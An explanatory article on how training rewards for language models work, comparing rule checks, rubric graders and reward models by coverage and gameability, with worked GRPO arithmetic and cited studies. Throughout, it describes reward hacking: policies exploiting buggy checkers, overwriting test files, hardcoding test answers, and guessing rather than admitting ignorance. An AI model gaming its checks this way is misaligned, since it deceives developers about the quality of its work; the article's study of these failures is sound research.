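# Rule checks, rubric graders and holistic judges as training rewards: how much each can grade and how easily each is gamed

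## How a training reward works, and what coverage and gameability mean

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, giving each attempt a number called the reward, and adjusting the system so that attempts with high rewards become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model has learned to continue text and to imitate example answers. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but a mathematical proof or a letter to a friend has no built-in score, so developers need another way to grade it. A short program can grade some tasks by comparing the answer with a known solution, but many others need a second language model to read the response and judge it. The choice of grader determines which tasks training can improve and how far developers can trust a rising reward.

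Researchers call the model being trained the policy. A grader is a program or model that turns one of the policy's responses into a reward.

### One round of training

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert summarizes the method as a cycle of sampling several answers to each question, shifting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating this with the same questions. A common algorithm for updating the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

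A round starts with a prompt. The policy writes a group of responses to it (64 in DeepSeekMath), and these differ because the policy draws each token, a word or piece of a word, at random from its own probabilities. The grader gives every response a reward. GRPO then turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how far the response stands above or below its own group:

advantage of a response = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

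Finally, the update raises the probability of every token in the responses with positive advantages and lowers it for the rest, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If the policy writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are correct, those two earn 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. To keep the steps small, GRPO clips how much a single update can change a token's probability and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

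The reward therefore acts only by comparison, so a mediocre response gains probability if the others in its group are worse. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Some developers discard such groups, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) calls dynamic sampling. The advantage also applies to the whole response, so a correct final answer reinforces faulty steps as much as sound ones.

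### Three graders, two prompts

One user might ask a model for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is Lambert's example of a problem with a known answer. Another might ask for a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died.

A rule check is a program that grades by fixed rules. For the sum of primes, it finds the number the policy put in a marked box at the end of its response, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For the letter, it can count the words or confirm that the father's name appears, but it can't determine whether the letter would comfort anyone.

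A rubric grader is a model that judges a response against a written list of criteria, and a formula then combines its judgments into one reward. For the letter, the criteria might be that it names the loss plainly, mentions something specific about the father, and avoids advice on how to grieve. For the maths problem, they might be that the response lists the eight primes, adds them correctly, and gives the total as 77. The rubric grader can give credit for the working, which the rule check ignores, but it can misread that working.

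A holistic judge scores or ranks whole responses without a list of criteria or a reference answer. The most common one in training is a neural reward model, a network that developers usually train on pairs of responses in which people have marked the better one. It can score both the letter and the sum. But its score for the sum depends on features that accompanied good answers in its training data, so a fluent, well-organized solution ending in 75 may score higher than it should.

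Coverage is the share of the tasks we care about that a grader can grade at all. The rule check can grade the sum, but only superficial features of the letter. Rubric graders and holistic judges can grade both. High coverage is no evidence of good grading, since a model that scored every text at random would cover everything.

A false positive is a bad response that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a good response that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are good, and recall is the share of good responses that the grader accepts. Recall depends only on how the grader treats good responses, while precision also depends on how many good responses there are. Suppose a grader misjudges 5% of good responses and 5% of bad ones. If 500 of 1,000 responses are good, it accepts 475 good responses and 25 bad ones, so precision and recall are both 95%. On a much harder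 problem, where only 10 of the 1,000 are good, it accepts nine or ten good responses and about fifty bad ones, so precision drops to about 16% even though recall is unchanged.

Gameability is how far training can raise a grader's reward without raising the quality that the reward stands for. A policy exploits this through reward hacking, which means learning to earn reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces reward hacking to the gap between the true objective and the proxy used in training, and connects it with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

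### How training amplifies a rare mistake

A small calculation shows how a gap of this kind can grow. Let 99.9% of the policy's responses to a prompt be honest answers, which score 0.80 on average. The other 0.1% contain an exploit, say a confident closing paragraph that the grader overrates, and score 0.95. Each round multiplies each type's share by its score and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one. The odds of exploit against honest answer therefore grow by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.1875 per round. If the exploit responses are in truth worthless and the honest ones deserve their 0.80, the run looks like this:

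| Round | Share of exploit | Average reward | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 3% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 49% | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 60 | 97% | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The exploit's share of outputs barely changes for the first twenty rounds. By round 60 the policy produces little else, and a developer who watches only the reward sees a successful run. A grader that gave the exploit 0 would have removed it in the first round, because its starting share of 0.1% would have been multiplied by zero.

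Real training is messier, but types of response that score above the average still become more common, and the others become rarer. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives this pattern from GRPO as a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to model natural selection. The calculation also applies to a check that gives only 1 or 0, because the scores can be averaged over many attempts. If honest attempts at a programming task passed the tests 80% of the time, and code that merely recognises the test inputs passed 95% of the time, their average scores would be 0.80 and 0.95, and the second type would become more common.

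If the exploit and the honest answer score exactly the same, their ratio never changes under the multiplying rule. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) takes this as its baseline, in which training filters out rejected responses and leaves the relative proportions of accepted ones unchanged. Actual training departs from the baseline because the same weights are used for every prompt. When the grader accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, training makes that kind of answer more likely on all prompts, and when the grader rejects it, training makes it less likely.

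To test this, Li and colleagues trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a check that accepted the right product and one wrong answer per problem. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer, so the check's error rate stayed fixed. When each problem had a different wrong answer, wrong answers fell from about 13% of accepted responses to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared one, wrong answers ended at 16% on average, but the runs varied widely and the median was 11%. At a larger step size, the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs. The evidence that wrong answers end up more common when shared is therefore stronger than the evidence that sharing always makes them increase, and the setting is far from a full-sized language model. Still, the results suggest why a stock phrase that a judge overrates on every prompt may be more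 dangerous than a misprint in one answer key.

### Why a test set does not measure gameability

Developers commonly evaluate a neural reward model by its accuracy, which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines as how often the model agrees with the true reward on which of two responses is better. The paper warns that accuracy can mislead when the responses in a benchmark differ from those the current policy writes.

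In the calculation above, a test set of 1,000 responses from the untrained policy would contain about one exploit, so a grader that misjudged only that response would be 99.9% accurate. After sixty rounds of training, the same unchanged grader misjudges 97% of the responses it receives, because the policy has learned to produce the responses that the grader wrongly rewards. The test set samples errors at the rate at which they occur before training. Training repeatedly samples responses and keeps those that score well, which amounts to a search for responses the grader overrates. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) makes the related point that a reward model must extrapolate as the policy moves further from the data on which the reward model was trained.

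A grader with a high error rate is not necessarily easy to game. In the model of Rad and colleagues, random errors only slow learning, provided that the grader accepts right responses more often than wrong ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found something similar in practice in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. When they corrupted up to 20% of the rewards while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the score with clean rewards, although their confidence intervals allow larger losses. A policy can learn to exploit errors only if they follow a pattern. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that different patterns of error can delay learning, halt it early or destroy it, and that the overall error rate is a poor guide to which will happen.

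### When the exploit is the only thing that pays

An exploit is most dangerous on a prompt that the policy cannot yet solve. Honest attempts all earn 0, so under the multiplying rule an exploit with any positive score grows to a 100% share in a single round, however small its starting share.

GRPO takes smaller steps, but they are just as one-sided. With 64 responses per group, an exploit that occurs in 0.1% of responses appears in about one group out of sixteen. The other fifteen groups contain only zeros and provide no training signal. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that when K of n responses earn the reward, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of √((n − K)/K). A single success among 64 therefore has an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. Discarding groups with uniform rewards doesn't prevent this, because the group with the exploit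 has mixed rewards and is kept.

Rad and colleagues point out that this kind of training can only reweight responses the policy already produces, so it cannot create one to which the policy gives zero probability. If the policy never produces the correct answer, that answer cannot earn any reward. Harder training problems can therefore make an unchanged grader more gameable, because they remove honest successes that would otherwise earn some of the reward.

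### Measuring the effect from outside

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that training logs alone cannot show whether a grader is accepting wrong responses. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on rewards from checks of correctness.) The same grader can return the same rewards whether all the responses it accepts are right or some are wrong, so even complete logs would be identical in both cases. When they trained a language model against an imperfect check, its reward rose while correctness fell. Detecting and correcting the fall both required a separate source of truth. They reversed the trend with a correction based on audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted responses are really correct.

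Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for neural reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a fixed 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They tested both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and picks the response with the highest proxy score out of n.

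The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues expressed the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy's distribution of responses has moved from the original:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the later loss. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further optimisation lowers it. Larger proxies and more preference data improved gold scores, and larger policies did not over-optimise more than smaller ones. The usual safeguard, a penalty on the divergence, had only the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers suspected this depended on their settings. They also acknowledged that the gold model cannot show where human labels differ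 from what people want, and that their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately.

Later research has found the same shape of curve and added detail to the law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, note that others have found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and that cautious scoring or combining several reward models reduces the damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) applied the design to program-based graders, training a policy against deliberately degraded checkers while an exact checker scored every response.

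Aouad and colleagues studied how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data, which the 2022 paper had not clearly answered. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, they varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, selecting or reweighting sampled responses rather than training a policy. The best attainable gold score grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory predicts the same growth in the best attainable score, and an early gain that rises with the square root of the divergence, as in the 2022 paper. More data therefore increases resistance to over-optimisation slowly. Under the idealised law, the full five-hundredfold increase raises the best attainable score by only about 40%.

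## Rule checks: what a program can grade and where it errs

A rule check compares a response with something that people must prepare before training starts: a reference answer, a set of tests, a countable requirement or a formal statement of a theorem. It covers only the tasks for which people can supply one of these.

### Matching a final answer

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) describes an answer checker as a program that extracts the final answer from a response, normalizes it, and compares it with the reference. Extraction usually means finding a marked box or a phrase such as "final answer". Normalizing removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces. The comparison may have several stages. One checker that Xin tested first looks for identical text, then checks for numbers that agree within a small tolerance, and finally passes both expressions to SymPy, an algebra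 program that can recognize that (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are the same answer.

This kind of check requires a problem with one correct answer that is short enough to match. Many maths problems don't qualify. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Big-Math*, filtered about 463,000 problems to build a training set for reinforcement learning. They flagged 40,509 problems that asked for a proof and 87,984 with several parts, with some overlap. They also flagged 117,018 multiple-choice questions. A program can grade these, but a policy can guess the right letter 25% to 50% of the time and get full reward despite bad reasoning. Albalak and colleagues rewrote about 47,000 of the multiple-choice questions as open questions.

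### Running code against tests

For a programming task, the check extracts the code from the response, runs it on a series of inputs in a separate process with a time limit, and compares each output with the expected one. It usually returns 1 only if every test passes. The check needs a test suite but no reference program, because very different programs can pass the same tests. A suite covers only a few of the inputs that the code might meet, and a pass is evidence only about those inputs.

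### Counting words and checking formats

A few lines of code can check whether a response follows certain simple instructions, such as to write three paragraphs, stay under 200 words or avoid a particular phrase. These checks need no reference answer. The benchmark IFEval popularized such instructions, and *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) describes checking them with short Python programs. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracted 8,887 requirements that code can check from about 5,000 prompts, or 1.78 per prompt, though the prompts came from a collection rich in them. Nearly a third required the response to include given text, and another 22% fixed the number of paragraphs. The paper leaves meaning and quality to other graders.

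Similar programs check tool calls, in which a model uses other software by writing a structured record in a format called JSON. The developer must specify the right tool and values in advance.

### Checking a formal proof

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Someone translates a theorem into a formal statement, the policy writes a proof, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. The kernel needs no reference proof and, unlike an answer checker, tests the whole argument. It can therefore grade the kind of problem that Albalak and colleagues had to filter out, as long as someone has written the formal statement.

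### How much rules can grade

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of coverage. It found that 60.3% of maths exam questions from Chinese schools had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could check, compared with 45.4% of college-level exam questions from at least 48 subjects.

These percentages depend on a question's format as well as its subject. The college questions were originally multiple choice, so a program could have graded all of them by letter before Su and colleagues removed the wrong options. Exams are also a favourable sample for rule checks, because somebody has already written down an answer to every question.

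Estimates from wider pools of tasks are less precise but point to lower coverage. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started with about 5 million instructions from educational websites and forums and ended up with about 1 million questions that had short, verifiable answers. That share, one in five, is only a rough guide, because some questions dropped out when their answers were behind a login, and some that remained need a model to compare the answers. *WildClaims* (2025) classed 79.6% of the 478,498 English conversations in a collection of real chatbot conversations as neither maths nor coding. Rules can't grade all of the remaining fifth either, since users who ask for help with code rarely supply tests.

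For paid work, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used a language model to rate 17,951 tasks from a US government database of occupations. Of the tasks it scored, the model classed 43.9% as physical. The rest averaged 5.2 on a ten-point scale of how easily the result can be verified, where 10 means a fully deterministic check by a program. A quarter of them scored 3 or less. The scale also gives credit for checks by rubrics and AI judges, so even 5.2 overstates how well rules alone can check these tasks. These newer figures don't replace the 60% and 45% of Su and colleagues, because they measure different things, but together they suggest that rules can fully grade only a minority of what people ask for or are paid to do.

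### Why style earns nothing

Within that minority, a rule check has the advantage that the policy cannot learn to earn reward through its tone. An answer checker discards everything except the final answer before it compares anything. If a response gives the sum of the primes below 20 as 75 instead of 77, the reward is 0, however long, polite or confident the explanation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that the reward is a known computation, so a developer can work out what it pushes the policy towards.

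A checker is software, and it can have bugs or test the wrong thing. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, rejects the claim that training on verifiable rewards is effectively free of reward hacking. It cites an earlier survey that makes this claim on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

### Bugs that reward wrong answers

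In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looked for bugs in rule checkers by fuzzing, or testing software with many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote a buggy and a strict version of each of three checkers (for arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls and small Python functions) and ran both versions on the same completions. A completion that the buggy version accepts and the strict one rejects is a candidate exploit.

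The bugs were ordinary programming mistakes. One version of the maths checker accepted the first number anywhere in the response, so a response could mention the right number, finish with a wrong one and still earn the reward. The JSON checker confirmed that the required fields were present but ignored their values. The code checker accepted a program that printed the expected text instead of returning the right value.

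| Checker | Wrong completions accepted, buggy version | Wrong completions accepted, strict version | Fix that removed most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 83.2% | 0% | Require a marked final answer |
| JSON tool calls | 86.9% | 0% | Check the values |
| Python functions | 55.7% | 0% | Ignore printed text, then add hidden tests |

The percentages are weak evidence of how often real checkers fail, because Ray planted the bugs and chose the completions to trigger them. The zeros also hold only for these completions. The speed with which a simple search found the exploits is more informative. Picking from a fixed pool of completions and using only the reward, the search found an exploit within two tries in 94 of 100 maths trials, and within four tries in all of them. When Ray repeatedly kept and varied the best-scoring maths completions, the buggy checker's average reward reached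 0.97, while only 15% of the completions were correct by the strict standard. With the strict checker, the average reward and the share of correct completions were both 0.76. Ray didn't train a language model, so the experiment shows that the exploits are easy to find by trial and error, but not that a full training run would converge on them.

Real checkers have similar faults. Ray ran 100 of the maths completions through math-verify, a widely used open-source checker, and it accepted 10 of the 60 wrong ones. All ten mentioned the right value in prose without stating it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on how strict the task is meant to be. The SymPy-based checker in Xin's audit makes a clearer error. Its numerical tolerance is one part in ten thousand, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer below 10,000 and, from 10,000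 upwards, accepted every one on which it gave a verdict. The error rate averaged over all sizes is 16%, but that average doesn't show that the errors depend on the size of the answer, a pattern that a policy could learn.

Gupta and Joshi find that answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while test suites mostly err by accepting incorrect programs. In one audit they cite, an automated attacker found a known-wrong patch that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Tests written by a language model can err in the opposite direction. In the same audit, 61.9% of model-written tests for software repairs rejected the correct patch.

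Such gaps can ruin training if the policy learns to exploit them. In one experiment in the synthesis, leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on separate problems almost unchanged, and wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. In other experiments, the policy could overwrite the test program, and 99.9% of one model's attempts ended up as hacks. A test suite is much safer when the policy cannot access the files that run it.

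### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker leaves less room for bugs of this kind, but the difficulty shifts to translating the mathematics into a formal statement. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that Lean's kernel certifies only the formal statement. If that statement doesn't match what the mathematician meant, a correct proof of it may be worthless.

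It is easy to make mistakes when translating a problem into Lean. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change meaning without any error message. A translator may also leave out part of the question. One benchmark problem asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, but the formal version contained only the inequality. Another problem, in an earlier version of the benchmark CombiBench, had assumptions that contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a trivial proof was enough.

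Aristotle, an AI theorem prover from the company Harmonic, proved a formal statement of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the statement was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. No one noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks for these defects on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable proof of a defect. The versions overlap and many warnings are harmless, so neither number gives an error rate. Half of the proven defects come from one benchmark, ProverBench, where 199 statements appear as axioms, so a prover can cite them as true without proving them.

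In training, a statement that is too weak does more damage than a false one, because a policy can earn full reward without proving the intended result. No policy can prove a false statement, so every attempt earns 0 and the problem only wastes computing time. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 unprovable statements. Neither solved any, but after the researchers corrected the wording, one solved three and the other two.

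The software around the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command called "apply?" could report success for a theorem that had not passed the normal kernel check, and at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Lean's developers have fixed it, and the Lean community has released a stricter evaluation tool, comparator, which limits the axioms a proof may use. No such tool can decide whether a statement matches its original. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to find mismatches in 92 problems, it caught 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of those it reported were real. The researchers still regard human review as the gold standard.

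### What one wrongly rejected answer costs

Strict checks can also reject correct answers. Ma and colleagues describe a physics question with the reference answer 4.9 J, where the rule check rejected the policy's answer of 4.9 N·m even though the units are equivalent. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) shows a checker rejecting the correct answer f(x) = 2x because the response put it in a box. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) measured a recall of only 47% for one rule checker on questions from many subjects.

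Trivial formatting causes much of the wrongful rejection of correct answers. Xin rewrote reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and gave them to four checkers. The most tolerant accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%, although these were different programs with different settings. In one common configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end could be enough for a rejection. Rejection rates in training will differ because policies don't produce all these variants equally often.

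The GRPO formula shows how a wrong rejection affects training. In the earlier group of eight answers, the two correct ones each had an advantage of +1.73. If the checker rejects one of them because of a full stop, the average reward drops to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.33. The accepted answer's advantage rises to +2.65, but the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers. Training therefore makes a correct answer less likely, and the total advantage of the two correct answers falls from 3.46 to 2.27.

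If the rejected answer had been the only correct one, the group would give no signal. That is most likely on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and most valuable. On an easy problem where all eight answers are correct, accurate grading would give no signal, but one wrong rejection creates a misleading one. The rejected answer gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. If the full stop is what distinguishes the rejected answer, training teaches the policy to leave out the full stop.

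This last effect can partly correct false negatives, because the policy learns the format that the checker accepts. Gupta and Joshi mention an odd case in which a policy began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. Changing the format or language does not help when the reference answer itself is wrong.

The measured effect of these errors on training is moderate. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues that the synthesis includes, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. A policy trained with these errors reached a final score of 51.82, against 54.46 when the researchers repaired them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a similar difference, an average gain of 2.0% on science and maths tasks from replacing math-verify with a model verifier. Its training kept rule checks for logic, code and instruction following.

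False positives appear to do more harm than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report a coding experiment by Rad and colleagues that varied the mix of random false positives and false negatives while keeping the sum of the two rates fixed. The policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives, 14.6 when most were false positives, and 20.8 when grading was accurate. Random errors are also less harmful than systematic ones. The experiment supports making a rule check somewhat too strict rather than too lenient, provided it still accepts enough correct answers on hard problems for the policy to learn from.

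## Checks that grade one part of a task and ignore the rest

Fixing the bugs and wrong reference answers described above would make a rule check accurate about what it tests, but it may test only part of what the user wants. A test suite can show that a function returns the right values, but not that another programmer could understand the code. A partial verifier reliably checks one aspect of a task and gives no information about the rest.

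A verifier that checks only part of a task can still work as its developer planned. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive only if the developer meant to reward valid reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe every grader as a form of compression, because it gives the same score to many different responses. A sound proof and a fabricated argument can therefore earn the same reward.

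### How training affects the unchecked parts

Let c be a response's score on the checked part of a task and u its quality in some unchecked respect. The user cares about both, but the reward is c alone. Under the multiplying rule from the first section, in which each round multiplies a response's share by its reward, one round changes the average of u by a simple amount:

change in average u = covariance of c and u ÷ average c

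The covariance is positive if responses that do well on the check also tend to be better in the unchecked respect, and negative if they tend to be worse.

Suppose that 40% of a policy's programs pass their tests and 30% of all its programs have good documentation. Training on a pass-or-fail check removes the failing programs, so the share with good documentation becomes whatever it was among the passing ones. If that was also 30%, the share stays the same while the pass rate rises to 100%, and training has neglected documentation. If only 10% of the passing programs had good documentation, perhaps because a length limit left less room for it, the share falls to 10%, and training has traded documentation for passes. The share can also rise, for example to 45%, if good documentation and correct code tend to occur together in the policy's output, as they do in careful programmers' work. In all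 three cases, training stops changing the programs once they all pass, because equal rewards provide no signal.

Real training also produces new behaviour and carries habits from one prompt to another, so the formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to merge

A practical standard for the whole task in software projects is whether the maintainers would merge a proposed change, called a pull request, into the code. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has compared this standard with automated tests in two studies.

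METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model couldn't see the tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the pull requests by hand and judged that none could be merged without more work.

Only four of those 15 pull requests had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. Apart from errors in the core function, these faults were about as common in the 11 pull requests that failed. This is the pattern of neglect, with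 little relation between the checked and unchecked qualities, although four passing pull requests are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

In a second, larger study, METR (2026) asked four actual maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, but accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such judgments vary. After METR scaled the results so that the human changes scored 100%, the models' success rate was still 24 points lower by the maintainers' judgment than by the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

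Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't check. Others failed to solve the problem or broke other code, errors that the tests were supposed to catch but missed.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human contributors. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. Both studies show how much a reward based on tests alone would leave out, but neither trained a model, so they do not show that rewarding test results caused the neglect.

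### Right answers from faulty arguments

In mathematics, a policy can reach the right number through bad logic or two errors that cancel out. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs in ordinary language and often accept incorrect proofs as valid. A Lean proof would avoid the problem, but only for theorems with a formal statement.

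Shao and colleagues instead trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 problems, mostly from competitions, and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians then marked a sample of the proofs against written guidelines: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The grader learned to list a proof's faults and then give a mark. If its output had the required format, its reward was:

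1 − |the grader's mark − the expert's mark|

This reward was itself a partial verifier, because it checked the grader's mark but not the faults the grader listed. A grader that gave a flawed proof the correct 0.5 earned full reward even if the error it described did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the mark. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so invented faults could cancel the credit for a correct mark.

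The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its marks. The meta-verifier that measured this improvement had also supplied the reward, which makes the figure weaker evidence. The developers trained the meta-verifier by comparing its scores with experts' scores, so its own explanations went unchecked. They argue that confirming a reported fault, as the meta-verifier does, is easier than finding one.

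The policy was trained to write proofs, and the trained grader supplied the reward. The policy also had to grade its own proofs, because it tended to rate them correct even when the grader easily found flaws. The proof's grade made up 76% of the reward, and an accurate, well-founded self-assessment made up the other 24%. A policy that wrote a worthless proof and correctly explained why it failed could earn 0.24, while rating the same proof perfect earned 0.

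In a more independent test, human experts judged that the finished system, which generated and revised many proofs per problem, had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These results suggest that the combination of grader, policy and extensive search works, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

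### Constraints satisfied at the expense of the request

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that training a model to follow countable instructions can worsen a quality the reward doesn't check. The researchers added constraints to ordinary requests, such as a minimum length, a list of required words and a number of highlighted passages, and rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for satisfying them. The reward did not depend on whether the response answered the request.

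The model's score on IFEval rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its score on IFBench, a new benchmark of constraints it wasn't trained on, rose from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model grades answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores for school maths and general knowledge fell by only one to two points, so it was mostly the general quality of answers that got worse.

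In the most extreme failure, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its price to maximize profit, and required at least 972 words, including "physical", "shoulder" and five uses of "interview". The policy repeated the required words in bold, over and over, instead of working out the price.

Pyatkin and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to grade responses as if the constraints had not been in the prompt, and it rated the responses from before the training higher. But obeying an odd constraint can make a response look worse to a judge that isn't given the constraint, so the drop on AlpacaEval 2 is better evidence of a general loss.

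### Guesses that score better than admissions of ignorance

Even on a simple factual question, correctness scoring ignores whether the policy admits that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider a grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance whenever p is above 0. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

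"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the prompt, giving one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know", and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%.

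The proposal is for benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. Suppose the policy answers a question eight times, with one lucky guess, five wrong guesses and two admissions of ignorance. GRPO would assign these advantages:

| Response | Number | Advantage with scores of 1 or 0 | Advantage when mistakes cost one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Wrong guess | 5 | −0.38 | −0.71 |
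| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.38 | +0.71 |

If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, training discourages a model from admitting it doesn't know as much as it discourages a wrong answer. Adding a penalty for wrong answers makes admitting ignorance score higher than being wrong, while a right answer still scores highest.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show that accuracy scores can hide large differences in error rates. Its model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong one lost a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. The models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show that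 a change in reward made the newer one decline more often. Kalai and colleagues likewise argue from the incentive itself, not from a training experiment.

### Neglect and cheating

In most of these cases the policy does the checked part of the task but leaves out or spoils something else, as when it writes a working program with no documentation. Cheating is different because the policy passes the check without doing even the part the check is meant to measure, for example by writing a program that only recognizes the test inputs and returns stored answers.

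A passing result often doesn't show whether the model did the task or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this doubt by changing the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7. The model was told to follow the description and to stop and report any conflict, so it could pass only by cheating.

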